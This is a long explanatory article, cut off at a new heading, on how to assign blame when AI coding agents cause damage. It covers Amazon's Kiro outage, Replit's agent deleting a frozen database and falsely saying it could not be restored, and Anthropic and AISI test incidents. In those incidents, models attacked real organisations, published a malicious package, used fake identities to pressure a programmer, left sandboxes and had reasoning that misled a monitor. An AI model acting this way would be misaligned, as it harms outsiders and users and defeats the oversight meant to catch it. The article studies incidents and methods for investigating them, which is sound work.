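Amazon replied the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. The problem was a misconfigured role, the set of permissions that a person or program works under on AWS. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

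The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, and Amazon described why it was able to do it, so the two accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If both accounts are right, the outage had at least two causes, because Cost Explorer would have kept running if the agent had chosen another repair or if the role had had narrower permissions. Amazon could fairly name the role as a cause, but a faulty role does not rule out the agent's choice as another, and Amazon offered no other grounds for "not AI".

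Amazon also described the scale of the outage in two ways. Its post said the outage affected one of 39 geographic regions, while its statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* said it affected one of two regions in mainland China. Both can be true, but the first sounds much smaller. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that Cost Explorer had failed for the whole Chinese partition, the part of AWS that serves mainland China. The harm was modest by any of these measures. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries and its computing, storage and database services kept working.

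### Who the user was

"User" normally means a customer, but here the user was an Amazon engineer, and Amazon also supplied the agent and ran the cloud. The label "user error" therefore shifted blame from a product Amazon sells to an engineer it employs, while responsibility stayed within the company.

Amazon may also have blamed the wrong person. It said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", but did not say who had set up the role or who had expected narrower permissions. In a large company, the people who create roles are often not the people who work under them. The engineer may have known no more about what the role allowed than Crane knew about what his token allowed at PocketOS. If so, someone at Amazon other than the engineer using Kiro made the error.

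Amazon had also encouraged its engineers to use the agent. According to Engadget, management set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, accuses Amazon of laying off staff, pushing the rest to use AI and then blaming them for supervising it badly. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, but Quinn gives no evidence that the engineer in this case was short of time or colleagues. The usage target is a stronger point against Amazon, because a company that sets one has some responsibility for how its staff supervise the agents.

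GeekWire noted that Amazon had a commercial reason to protect Kiro's reputation. Potential subscribers would worry more about an agent that deletes working systems than about a misconfigured access role inside Amazon. Amazon could still be right about permissions, so its argument needs checking on its merits.

### The default setting

Amazon's first defence was that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. Customers have to turn this check off themselves, so by Amazon's reasoning a human must have done so.

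This defence does not fit well with blaming the misconfigured role. The harness makes the approval requests, whereas the role belongs to the cloud account, and widening the role does not switch the requests off. With its default settings, Kiro should have asked before deleting the environment, however much access it had.

Kiro may have asked for permission and received it from the engineer. It would then matter whether the request made clear that a live service would go down. Somebody may instead have allowed Kiro to act without asking, which would have been less reckless if they believed that the role was narrow. The employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests this explanation. Or the default may not have worked as Amazon described, which would be a defect in the product. Amazon did not say in its reply which of these happened, so the default shows that Kiro had a safeguard but not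 why it did not help.

### "Any developer tool"

Amazon's best argument is the comparison with other tools. A role that permits deletion permits it for anyone or anything that uses it, including a tired engineer or a buggy script, and a narrower role would have stopped them all. Some engineers at other companies took a similar view. Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not", nobody should have so much access without peer review.

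The comparison between Kiro and ordinary tools leaves out how often each would use the permission to destroy something. A role makes deletion possible, but somebody or something still has to choose it. An ordinary tool leaves that choice to its user, and an ordinary script deletes what its author told it to delete. Kiro reportedly assessed a problem and chose deletion as the best fix.

Suppose a company's engineers carry out 10,000 repairs a year with permissions that are too broad. If they wrongly delete a live environment in one repair out of 10,000, the company can expect one such outage a year. If it gives all the repairs to an agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000, it can expect ten. In both cases, it is true that "the same issue could occur", and narrower permissions would prevent the outages. But switching to the agent would add nine outages a year. These rates are invented,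 and Amazon would need the real ones to show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence.

There is reason to suspect that AI agents and people make mistakes at different rates. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, argued in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) that human operators understand the wider environment and know what they should not do, while an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to" in pursuit of its goal. That is a generalisation, and people break things too. Holger Mueller, of the analyst firm Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that AI code should be judged against "the human error rate". He added that mistakes could spread further if all the big cloud companies relied on the same AI coding platform. A model's recurring mistakes reach everyone who uses it, rather than the one team affected by an engineer's bad habit.

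An Amazon spokesperson once told The Register, a technology news site, that the company had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. This claim about rates is more relevant than "any tool could do it", and more cautious. Its value depends on how thoroughly Amazon looked for such evidence. A proper comparison would record which changes involved an agent and compare them with similar work by people, since engineers might give agents mostly easy jobs.

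### The remedy

Amazon reported that it had added "numerous safeguards" and named one, mandatory peer review for production access. Some critics treated this as an admission of fault. *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a developer's blog post that the AI Incident Database republished, asks why Amazon needed systemic safeguards if the cause was just user error. Adding safeguards is consistent with user error, because companies put guards on machines precisely because users make mistakes. But the remedy does show that AWS had not previously required a second person to agree in such cases, and the company was responsible for that gap regardless of what the engineer did.

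The Stack noticed that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague only approves the engineer's access beforehand, the review will not stop a deletion the agent later decides to make. Requiring approval for every change might well have prevented the outage, but the agent would save less time. People also tire of checking. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for scanning code. In it, 96 percent did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, yet only 48 percent always checked it before committing it.

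Neither version of the rule would make Kiro less likely to choose deletion. The rule also protects only Amazon's own systems, so it doesn't help customers who give Kiro too broad a role.

### What AWS tells its customers about human error

Amazon ended its reply by praising its "Correction of Error" process, an internal review that follows an incident. AWS recommends the process to customers in *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, and advises them to "always ask why the human error was possible". In *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, AWS says a common bad practice is to identify only human errors and not provide training or automation to prevent them.

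The method is to ask "why?" about five times, each time about the previous answer. In AWS's example, somebody takes a wrong action because of a typing mistake. The mistake gets through because nothing validates the input, and nothing validates it because the command-line program lacks that feature. The inquiry therefore ends with a repair to the tool.

Amazon's public account of the Cost Explorer outage went beyond the engineer to peer review. But each "why" normally gets one answer, so an incident with two causes needs two chains of "whys."

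| Question | Following the permissions | Following the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Cost Explorer stop? | Kiro reportedly deleted its environment | Kiro reportedly deleted its environment |
| Why did that happen? | The role allowed it | Kiro judged deletion the best repair |
| Why was that so? | Somebody had misconfigured the role | Amazon gave no explanation |
| Why did nobody catch it? | AWS did not require peer review | Amazon gave no explanation |
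| What did Amazon say it changed? | Peer review became mandatory | Nothing specific to Kiro |

AWS has previously traced outages to both human error and its own software. In February 2017, an employee working on its storage service, S3, entered part of a command incorrectly and removed far more servers than intended, causing a major outage, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. That mistake gave AWS a stronger case for blaming user error than it had in 2025. But AWS also wrote that the tool "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", and it slowed the tool down and added safeguards. After a much larger outage in October 2025, AWS blamed "faulty automation" and switched that automation off worldwide until it could fix the bug, GeekWire reported.

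Quinn thinks AWS is generally excellent at admitting its failures and turns defensive only when somebody mentions AI. He could not recall the company ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage. The size of the outages explains part of the contrast. Those of 2017 and October 2025 were big enough to call for a full technical account, whereas in February Amazon was answering a newspaper about a small one. But even in a short answer, Amazon could have said whether Kiro should have behaved as it reportedly did.

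### The disputed second incident

The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", which a casual reader would take to mean that there was no second event.

GeekWire noted that the newspaper's original article already included Amazon's acknowledgement of a second incident, which Amazon said had not affected a "customer-facing AWS service". After GeekWire published its story, a spokesperson said the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The tool involved was Amazon Q Developer, another coding assistant, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. If the spokesperson was right, the newspaper had assigned the incident to the wrong division, and Amazon was entitled to a correction. But the employees who spoke to the newspaper were worried that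 the company's AI tools kept causing disruptions, and which division had the second one makes little difference to that worry.

### The deleted reference to AI

Three weeks later Amazon corrected the Financial Times again, this time about its retail website. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company reportedly lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March 2026 and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. Both did far more harm than the Cost Explorer outage. The second lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out.

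Amazon staff prepared a document about the outages for a meeting on 10 March. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Roytburg credits the discovery to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Tech Brew and Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026) credit CNBC.

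It is unclear why the line was deleted. Whoever removed it may have wanted to hide an embarrassing fact, or may have thought it wrong or unproven, since later discussion can correct what a draft's writer believed. Still, the line shows that somebody inside Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, so journalists did not invent the idea. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, also told staff that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully in place, according to documents that CNBC obtained.

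Amazon responded publicly that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. Those claims are compatible with more of the deleted line than they seem to be, because an engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. Something similar happened in the one incident that Amazon acknowledged, in which an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

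In the same post Amazon described the cause of that incident as "unrelated to AI". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the advice was a but-for cause if the engineer would not have made the change without it. Amazon could reasonably blame the wiki if the page itself contained the mistaken instruction, since it would then have misled a human reader just as badly. But "inferred" suggests that the tool drew its own conclusion, and somebody reading the page directly might have noticed how old it was. On 12 March Roytburg quoted Amazon as blaming "an agent" where the post has "an AI tool", so the company may have edited the wording.

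On another point, Amazon was franker in this post than in the one in February. It admitted that its own systems had let an engineering team's mistake do more damage than it should have. This explanation identifies a weakness in the company's safeguards as well as a person's mistake, as AWS advises its customers to do. The reported remedy was also broader. For 90 days, any critical change to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers would need stricter review and fuller documentation. Amazon denied reports that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change.

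Meta reportedly faced a similar question in the same month, after an employee acted on advice from an internal agent. The advice is one of the causes even if the agent itself changed nothing, though an employee who follows advice without checking it may also deserve criticism.

### Replit's answer

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, took a different approach in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, was trying out Replit's agent and had put the project under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing should change. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself, Fortune reported.

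Masad wrote that the agent had deleted production data, and called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He could have blamed Lemkin instead, for letting an experimental tool near data Lemkin cared about. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases and improved its rollback system. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and chat but cannot change the code. The harness would then enforce a freeze, which the agent may ignore if it is only a request.

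The two companies' remedies were more alike than their explanations. Both limited what an agent could reach, and neither company announced any change to the model. But Replit built the separation into its product, so customers other than Lemkin got it too, whereas the one safeguard Amazon named was a rule for its own staff.

Blaming the user would also have been harder for Masad than for Amazon. Amazon was blaming an unnamed employee who could not easily argue back, while Lemkin was a customer who had described the whole episode on social media. Replit also supplied both the agent and the platform it ran on. A public admission of fault does not commit a company to paying, either, and a year later Replit's terms still excluded liability for property damage.

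Sometimes users blame themselves, and their accounts can be more convincing than a company's. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course material. Because of a set-up mistake on Grigorev's new laptop, the automation had mixed up real systems with duplicates to clean up. He recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes without the usual checks. His account is more convincing because he identified his own mistake and the checks he had skipped, and he had no product to protect. But he was explaining his own part, and his account does not settle whether a better agent would have stopped to ask.

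### How incident databases record causes

People often use public databases to estimate how often agents cause damage, and these databases draw mainly on press reports. The OECD's incident monitor publishes AI-generated summaries that also explain why each event qualifies as an incident. These summaries can present causes with more certainty than the evidence supports.

The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes the outages to the AI system's "malfunction" and describes "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. But the newspaper's sources had said that engineers allowed Kiro to make changes. Whether the deletion exceeded that permission depends on the prompt, the settings and any approval, none of which Amazon described. "Malfunction" is also doubtful, because an agent can work as built and still make a poor decision. The summary also refers to at least two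 AWS outages, although Amazon accepts only one.

The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), dated 10 March, attributes failures in both the online store and AWS to poor review of AI-generated code. The next day, Amazon denied that AI-written code or AWS was involved, but the entry does not mention the denial. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* attributes the SaaStr case to "malfunction and misuse" without explaining who misused what, and refers to permanent data loss although Lemkin got his data back. The OECD entry on PocketOS repeats the mistaken 30-hour figure for the outage.

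The AI Incident Database is more careful about Kiro. Its title for incident 1442 describes the tool as "Reportedly Implicated" in the outage, which leaves open whether the agent, the role or the engineer was mainly at fault. The database lists five reports on the incident, but they are not all independent, because much of the coverage relies on the same four people who spoke to the Financial Times. According to the republished blog post, a human's changes would typically have needed another engineer's approval, but Kiro's did not trigger this requirement. If true, this would be important evidence against Amazon's "any tool" argument. But the post gives no source for it, and it also describes Kiro as an internal tool, although Amazon sells it to the public.

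To tell the causes apart, a database's editors would need the prompt, the agent's log, the permissions and approval settings in force, and a record of what the harness showed the engineer. Newspapers seldom have these, and the company that has them is often a party to the dispute. Editors could more realistically record each party's explanation as a dated claim and add later corrections. An entry on the Cost Explorer incident could then attribute "agent chose deletion" to the newspaper's sources and "misconfigured role" to Amazon, without choosing between them.

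Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it gains if companies believe that such damage is common. The report's criterion excludes attacks but not user mistakes, so the total doesn't show how often the agent was to blame. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely. Any such count also misses incidents that companies don't disclose. The Cost Explorer outage drew no customer inquiries and made the news two months later because Amazon employees talked to a reporter.

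## Testing whether the prompt, the settings or the model caused the damage

Amazon said the Cost Explorer outage could have happened with any developer tool. Its engineers could have tested that claim by rebuilding the service's environment in a separate account, giving Kiro the original request and permissions a hundred times, and counting how often it chose to delete the environment. They could then have tried a clearer request, a narrower role and a different model, one at a time. Anthropic ran similar experiments in 2026, after its models broke into real organisations' systems during safety tests, and revised its explanation because of the results.

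### Changing one layer at a time

To test whether the prompt, the settings or the model contributed to the damage, an investigator changes one of them, holds everything else fixed, and compares how often the agent does harm over many runs with and without the change. A single rerun shows little, because language models choose their words partly at random, and the same agent can delete a database in one run and stop to ask in the next. Even 20 runs can be too few. An agent that does harm in one run out of ten, on average, has about a 12 percent chance of doing none in 20 runs.

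| Layer changed | Example | What a large fall in harm would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Say which systems are off limits | Clearer instructions would have helped |
| Settings | Close the internet connection or narrow a token | Tighter restrictions would have helped |
| Model | Use another model, or the same one trained differently | The model's behaviour was one of the causes |

The results can't be divided into shares of blame, because the effects of different changes overlap. Suppose an agent does harm in 80 runs out of 100. On its own, a clearer prompt cuts this to 20, tighter permissions cut it to none, and a different model cuts it to 30. The three changes prevent 60, 80 and 50 harmful runs, a total of 190 when there were only 80, because each prevents many of the same ones. An experiment can therefore show that the user's prompt was a cause without ruling out the model as another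 cause. It can also show that a claim of user error is wrong, for example if the agent still does harm in 78 runs after somebody adds the instruction that the user supposedly forgot.

Investigators can rerun the task from the beginning or replay the real incident. In a replay, they cut off the incident's log shortly before the damage, change one thing and let the model continue from there. This keeps the real circumstances, but the log also contains everything the agent had already done, which may lead the model to carry on in the same way. A fresh run avoids that problem but needs a convincing copy of the original environment.

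### Anthropic's two explanations

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In one kind of test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that in three such exercises its models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration, and set no limits on where they could look.

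The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic had written the prompt, shared responsibility for the settings and trained the models, so it had no customer to blame. It still had to choose between faulting its testing and faulting its product. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", alignment being whether a model acts as its makers intend. It reasoned that the models had been misinformed and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones, but it conceded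 that Mythos 5 had gone further to publish its package than it should have, whatever it believed.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named both operational and alignment failures. In the full assessment, which followed on 9 September, Anthropic described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they read evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic regretted making strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

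Anthropic was investigating itself, and it used language models to classify most of the results. But the September findings are easier to believe than the July ones because they reflect worse on its product. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, since a grading program that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both conditions.

### Replaying the incidents

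Anthropic replayed the log of Mythos 5's attack on real systems from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. If the model had attacked only because it took real systems for simulations, the clearer signs should have lowered that share.

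The researchers then added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a copy. After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The false statement in the prompt did matter, since correcting it changed what the model did. But the false statement does not explain why the model so often carried on just after writing that its target might be real.

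The model was also capable of understanding the evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one by one, without the rest of the log, the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

Opus 4.7 needed a different correction. It had recognised the company as real from the start, so further proof made almost no difference. It acted against the company in 69 percent of unedited replays and in 67 percent after Anthropic inserted a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those remaining cases the model only read information. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

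The case for blaming the prompt is strongest here. Its writer had not ruled out attacking a real company, and one sentence about authorisation would probably have prevented the attack. But the question of ownership or permission appeared in the model's reasoning in only 1.5 percent of replays.

Results from the internal research model show why one run is not enough. In July, Anthropic noted that only its most recent model had stopped unprompted, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When Anthropic later replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the apparent progress was probably luck.

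Anthropic also tested a clearer instruction, the remedy that vendors most often recommend to users, by reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 percent when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40 percent when it had taken three.

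So instructions work, and their position matters as well as their content. These replays began in the middle of runs that were already going wrong, and a rule that is present from the start might hold better. But three turns is very few compared with the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run, and a user who writes a rule at the beginning of a long task cannot easily keep it as the most recent text in the model's context.

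### What isolation would have prevented

In September Anthropic still held to its operational explanation, that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is hard to dispute, since a model without a connection cannot reach a real company. Both explanations are partly right, because the misconfiguration gave the models internet access, and what they did with it depended on how Anthropic had trained them.

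In the fourth incident, more of the blame falls on the harness. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it with the command provided. The command did not work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended, and in the meantime it broke into an outsider's machine. Its conduct was not good, but the incident is weak evidence about whether the model would have stopped if the command had worked.

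Replays support this reading. Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the point at which its own target had shut down, and gave it a working way to abandon the task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time. When the option appeared later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up in 40 percent of replays.

Settings available to ordinary customers would also have helped, though more with some models than with others. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate program checks each action the agent proposes and can refuse it. Anthropic estimates that this program would have refused 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's. After a refusal, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which the program usually refused too.

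Isolation also works only if the model can't break out of it. The review that uncovered Anthropic's incidents began because OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. If a customer's agent escaped that way, the customer could hardly be blamed for insecure settings.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If an agent discovers that such a claim is false, it has no instruction left to follow. The advice is equally useful to someone who tells a coding agent that it is working on a test copy.

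### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten runs, agents took actions the exercise did not allow against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code. The programmer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

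AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access open and switched off the developers' safety filters. It also had not told the agents to keep away from real people. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI wrote in its technical report that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Some of the prompts were also faulty and led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. Willison thought the open connection and missing filters made the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

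Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they do not explain which models attacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs using Mythos 5 were affected, or 21 percent. One of the 35 runs using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was affected, or 3 percent. AISI flagged none of the 44 runs using the other five models. If open internet access were the whole explanation, the rates should have been closer.

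This comparison was not controlled. A weaker model might cause less trouble simply because it gets less far, and the runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI provides more direct evidence about the faulty prompts, reporting that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. Incomplete instructions contributed to the incident, but correcting them would not have prevented all of it.

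AISI followed this up with experiments in simulated copies of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often went ahead with an attack even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. It reports similar results for models from other companies, though Mythos 5 stood out. In an accompanying post, AISI (2026) treats containment and alignment as separate parts of the same incident, and says a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well.

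### Changing the model

Replaying a log from another agent's run is a poor way to compare models, because each model starts from decisions it might never have made. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that its models could run from the beginning. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another set was closer to ordinary customers' work, including software engineering, data engineering and running servers. The agent could not finish these tasks without getting past the boundary of its sandbox.

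| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The model clearly makes a difference. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did serious harm in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. Newer models are not always safer, though, since these two newer models did worse in that exercise than four of the older ones. A model that is careful in one kind of task also may not be careful in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in technical work, but it did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs.

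These rates are probably higher than customers would see, because the program that runs the exercises tries to provoke bad behaviour. It also adapts to each model, so the conditions are not perfectly constant. In the hacking exercise, every model that did serious harm had first written that its surroundings were fake in some way, which was true in this case. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in such tests because of better training or because they noticed they were being tested.

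A cleaner experiment varies only the training, which no user could have changed. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. It then scored the resulting model for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The new model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the half-trained version that both came from.

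Before release, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind. It trained another without them and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, the two differed only slightly in safety tests, and the company released the second. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Users do dislike agents that keep stopping to ask, so usability was reasonable to consider. But if an agent trained this way later does something drastic without asking, the cause could be its training, the user's prompt or both.

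### Evidence from ordinary work

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use because hacking exercises, unlike most jobs, instruct the agent to attack something. The sandbox results make this less reassuring, since those tasks involved no hacking and several models on sale in 2026 still tried to cross the boundary in about half the runs or more.

Anthropic searched training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, such as an explicit instruction, and then argued its way around it. It found this in about 2 to 4 percent of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In one, the instructions warned that running a certain program could compromise security, and the model ran it anyway, reasoning that it was "only an image optimizer". Many of the training tasks were flawed, and customers' tasks differ from them, so the rate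 cannot be applied to customers' use. The episodes still show that a model can read a prohibition, restate it correctly and break it, which is what Crane believed had happened at PocketOS. Telling a user to write clearer rules does not address that kind of failure.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has collected cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 from public sources, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Twenty-one of the 24 come from Anthropic's system cards, which report the company's tests of new models. Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes so much, and the list, like Cyera's count, cannot show how often agents misbehave.

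A customer who relies too much on system cards to choose a safer model may be misled, even though the cards include scores for destructive or reckless actions in tests before release. The system card for Mythos 5 described its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the later hacking exercise Mythos 5 did serious harm about twice as often. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal the problem, because it had never tested an exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. It has since added such an exercise to its tests.

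A good score therefore covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. A customer's own record of trouble-free use is similarly limited, because it may never have included an impossible task.

### Why a confession proves little

After an agent does damage, its user often asks it why. The reply can be striking, and Crane put his agent's reply in the title of his post. Readers tend to treat such a reply like a person's confession, as if the agent remembered the act and had reasons to deny it.

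A model replies by generating text that fits the log and the question. It may describe the log correctly, but its explanation of its motives is newly written, and Anthropic found that it depends heavily on how the question is put. Opus 4.7 answered 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to attack the real company. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that nobody had. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers normally and in 27 percent when told that its answer was a private note. Unlike Opus 4.7, it tended to admit less when confronted. When it had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56 percent of cases.

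Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the logs of the three main incidents as if the actions were their own, and asked whether the reasoning was biased. Neither model had taken part in the incidents, but both answered yes nearly every time. Mythos 5, which was responsible for the worst of the incidents, answered yes only 23 percent of the time when asked the same question about its own log.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were right about the logs, so a confession can be accurate. An accurate confession is about as useful as any other competent reader's opinion of the same log. If an agent lists the rules it broke, the user can check the list against the rule file. If it writes that it guessed instead of checking, the log may show that no check took place, but the confession adds nothing to the log. An agent's account can also be wrong, as when Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore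 his database.

Excuses deserve the same caution. Anthropic's July explanation rested largely on Mythos 5's repeated statement that it was in a simulation. The model's reasoning also misled one of the company's own monitoring programs, which flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50 percent when it could see only the actions and their results. Anthropic also found signs of unstated doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers them weak evidence.

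### Who can run the tests

To repeat Anthropic's replays, a customer would need the exact model that was running at the time, the means to run it hundreds of times, a copy of the systems the agent had touched, and the complete log, including the vendor's hidden instructions and the model's reasoning. After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane had his own rule file and what Cursor had shown him.

Before these incidents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argued that public reports leave out the material needed to tell causes apart, such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history, partly because it is sensitive. It calls for activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR goes further and says a serious investigation requires outside investigators who can run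 the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

In September, METR and Anthropic agreed that METR would investigate all four incidents on roughly these terms. METR can read transcripts from outside the period in question, and Anthropic employees can give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. AISI also wanted METR to review its incident and was still working out the scope in August.

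METR's later work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, drew on much more internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. If Anthropic redacted as much about the incidents, outsiders would learn METR's conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

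A small firm that has lost a database will not get an investigation of either kind, but it can run a rough version of the test itself. It could set up a dummy project with worthless data, leave a decoy token in an unrelated file, run the agent 50 times with the original prompt and rules, and count how often it takes the token. If the agent rarely does, the firm has learned little, because the vendor may have changed the model or the harness since the accident. If the agent keeps taking the token despite a rule against it, the firm has better evidence than any confession, and a reason to doubt that a clearer prompt would have saved its data.

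## Whom the public and mock jurors blame

Few people who hear about an accident with an AI agent will rerun the agent or read its log. Most judge from a short account by the user, the vendor or a journalist. Experiments suggest that blame depends heavily on which facts the account includes, especially on who seems to have chosen the harmful step.

### Two deletions in autumn 2026

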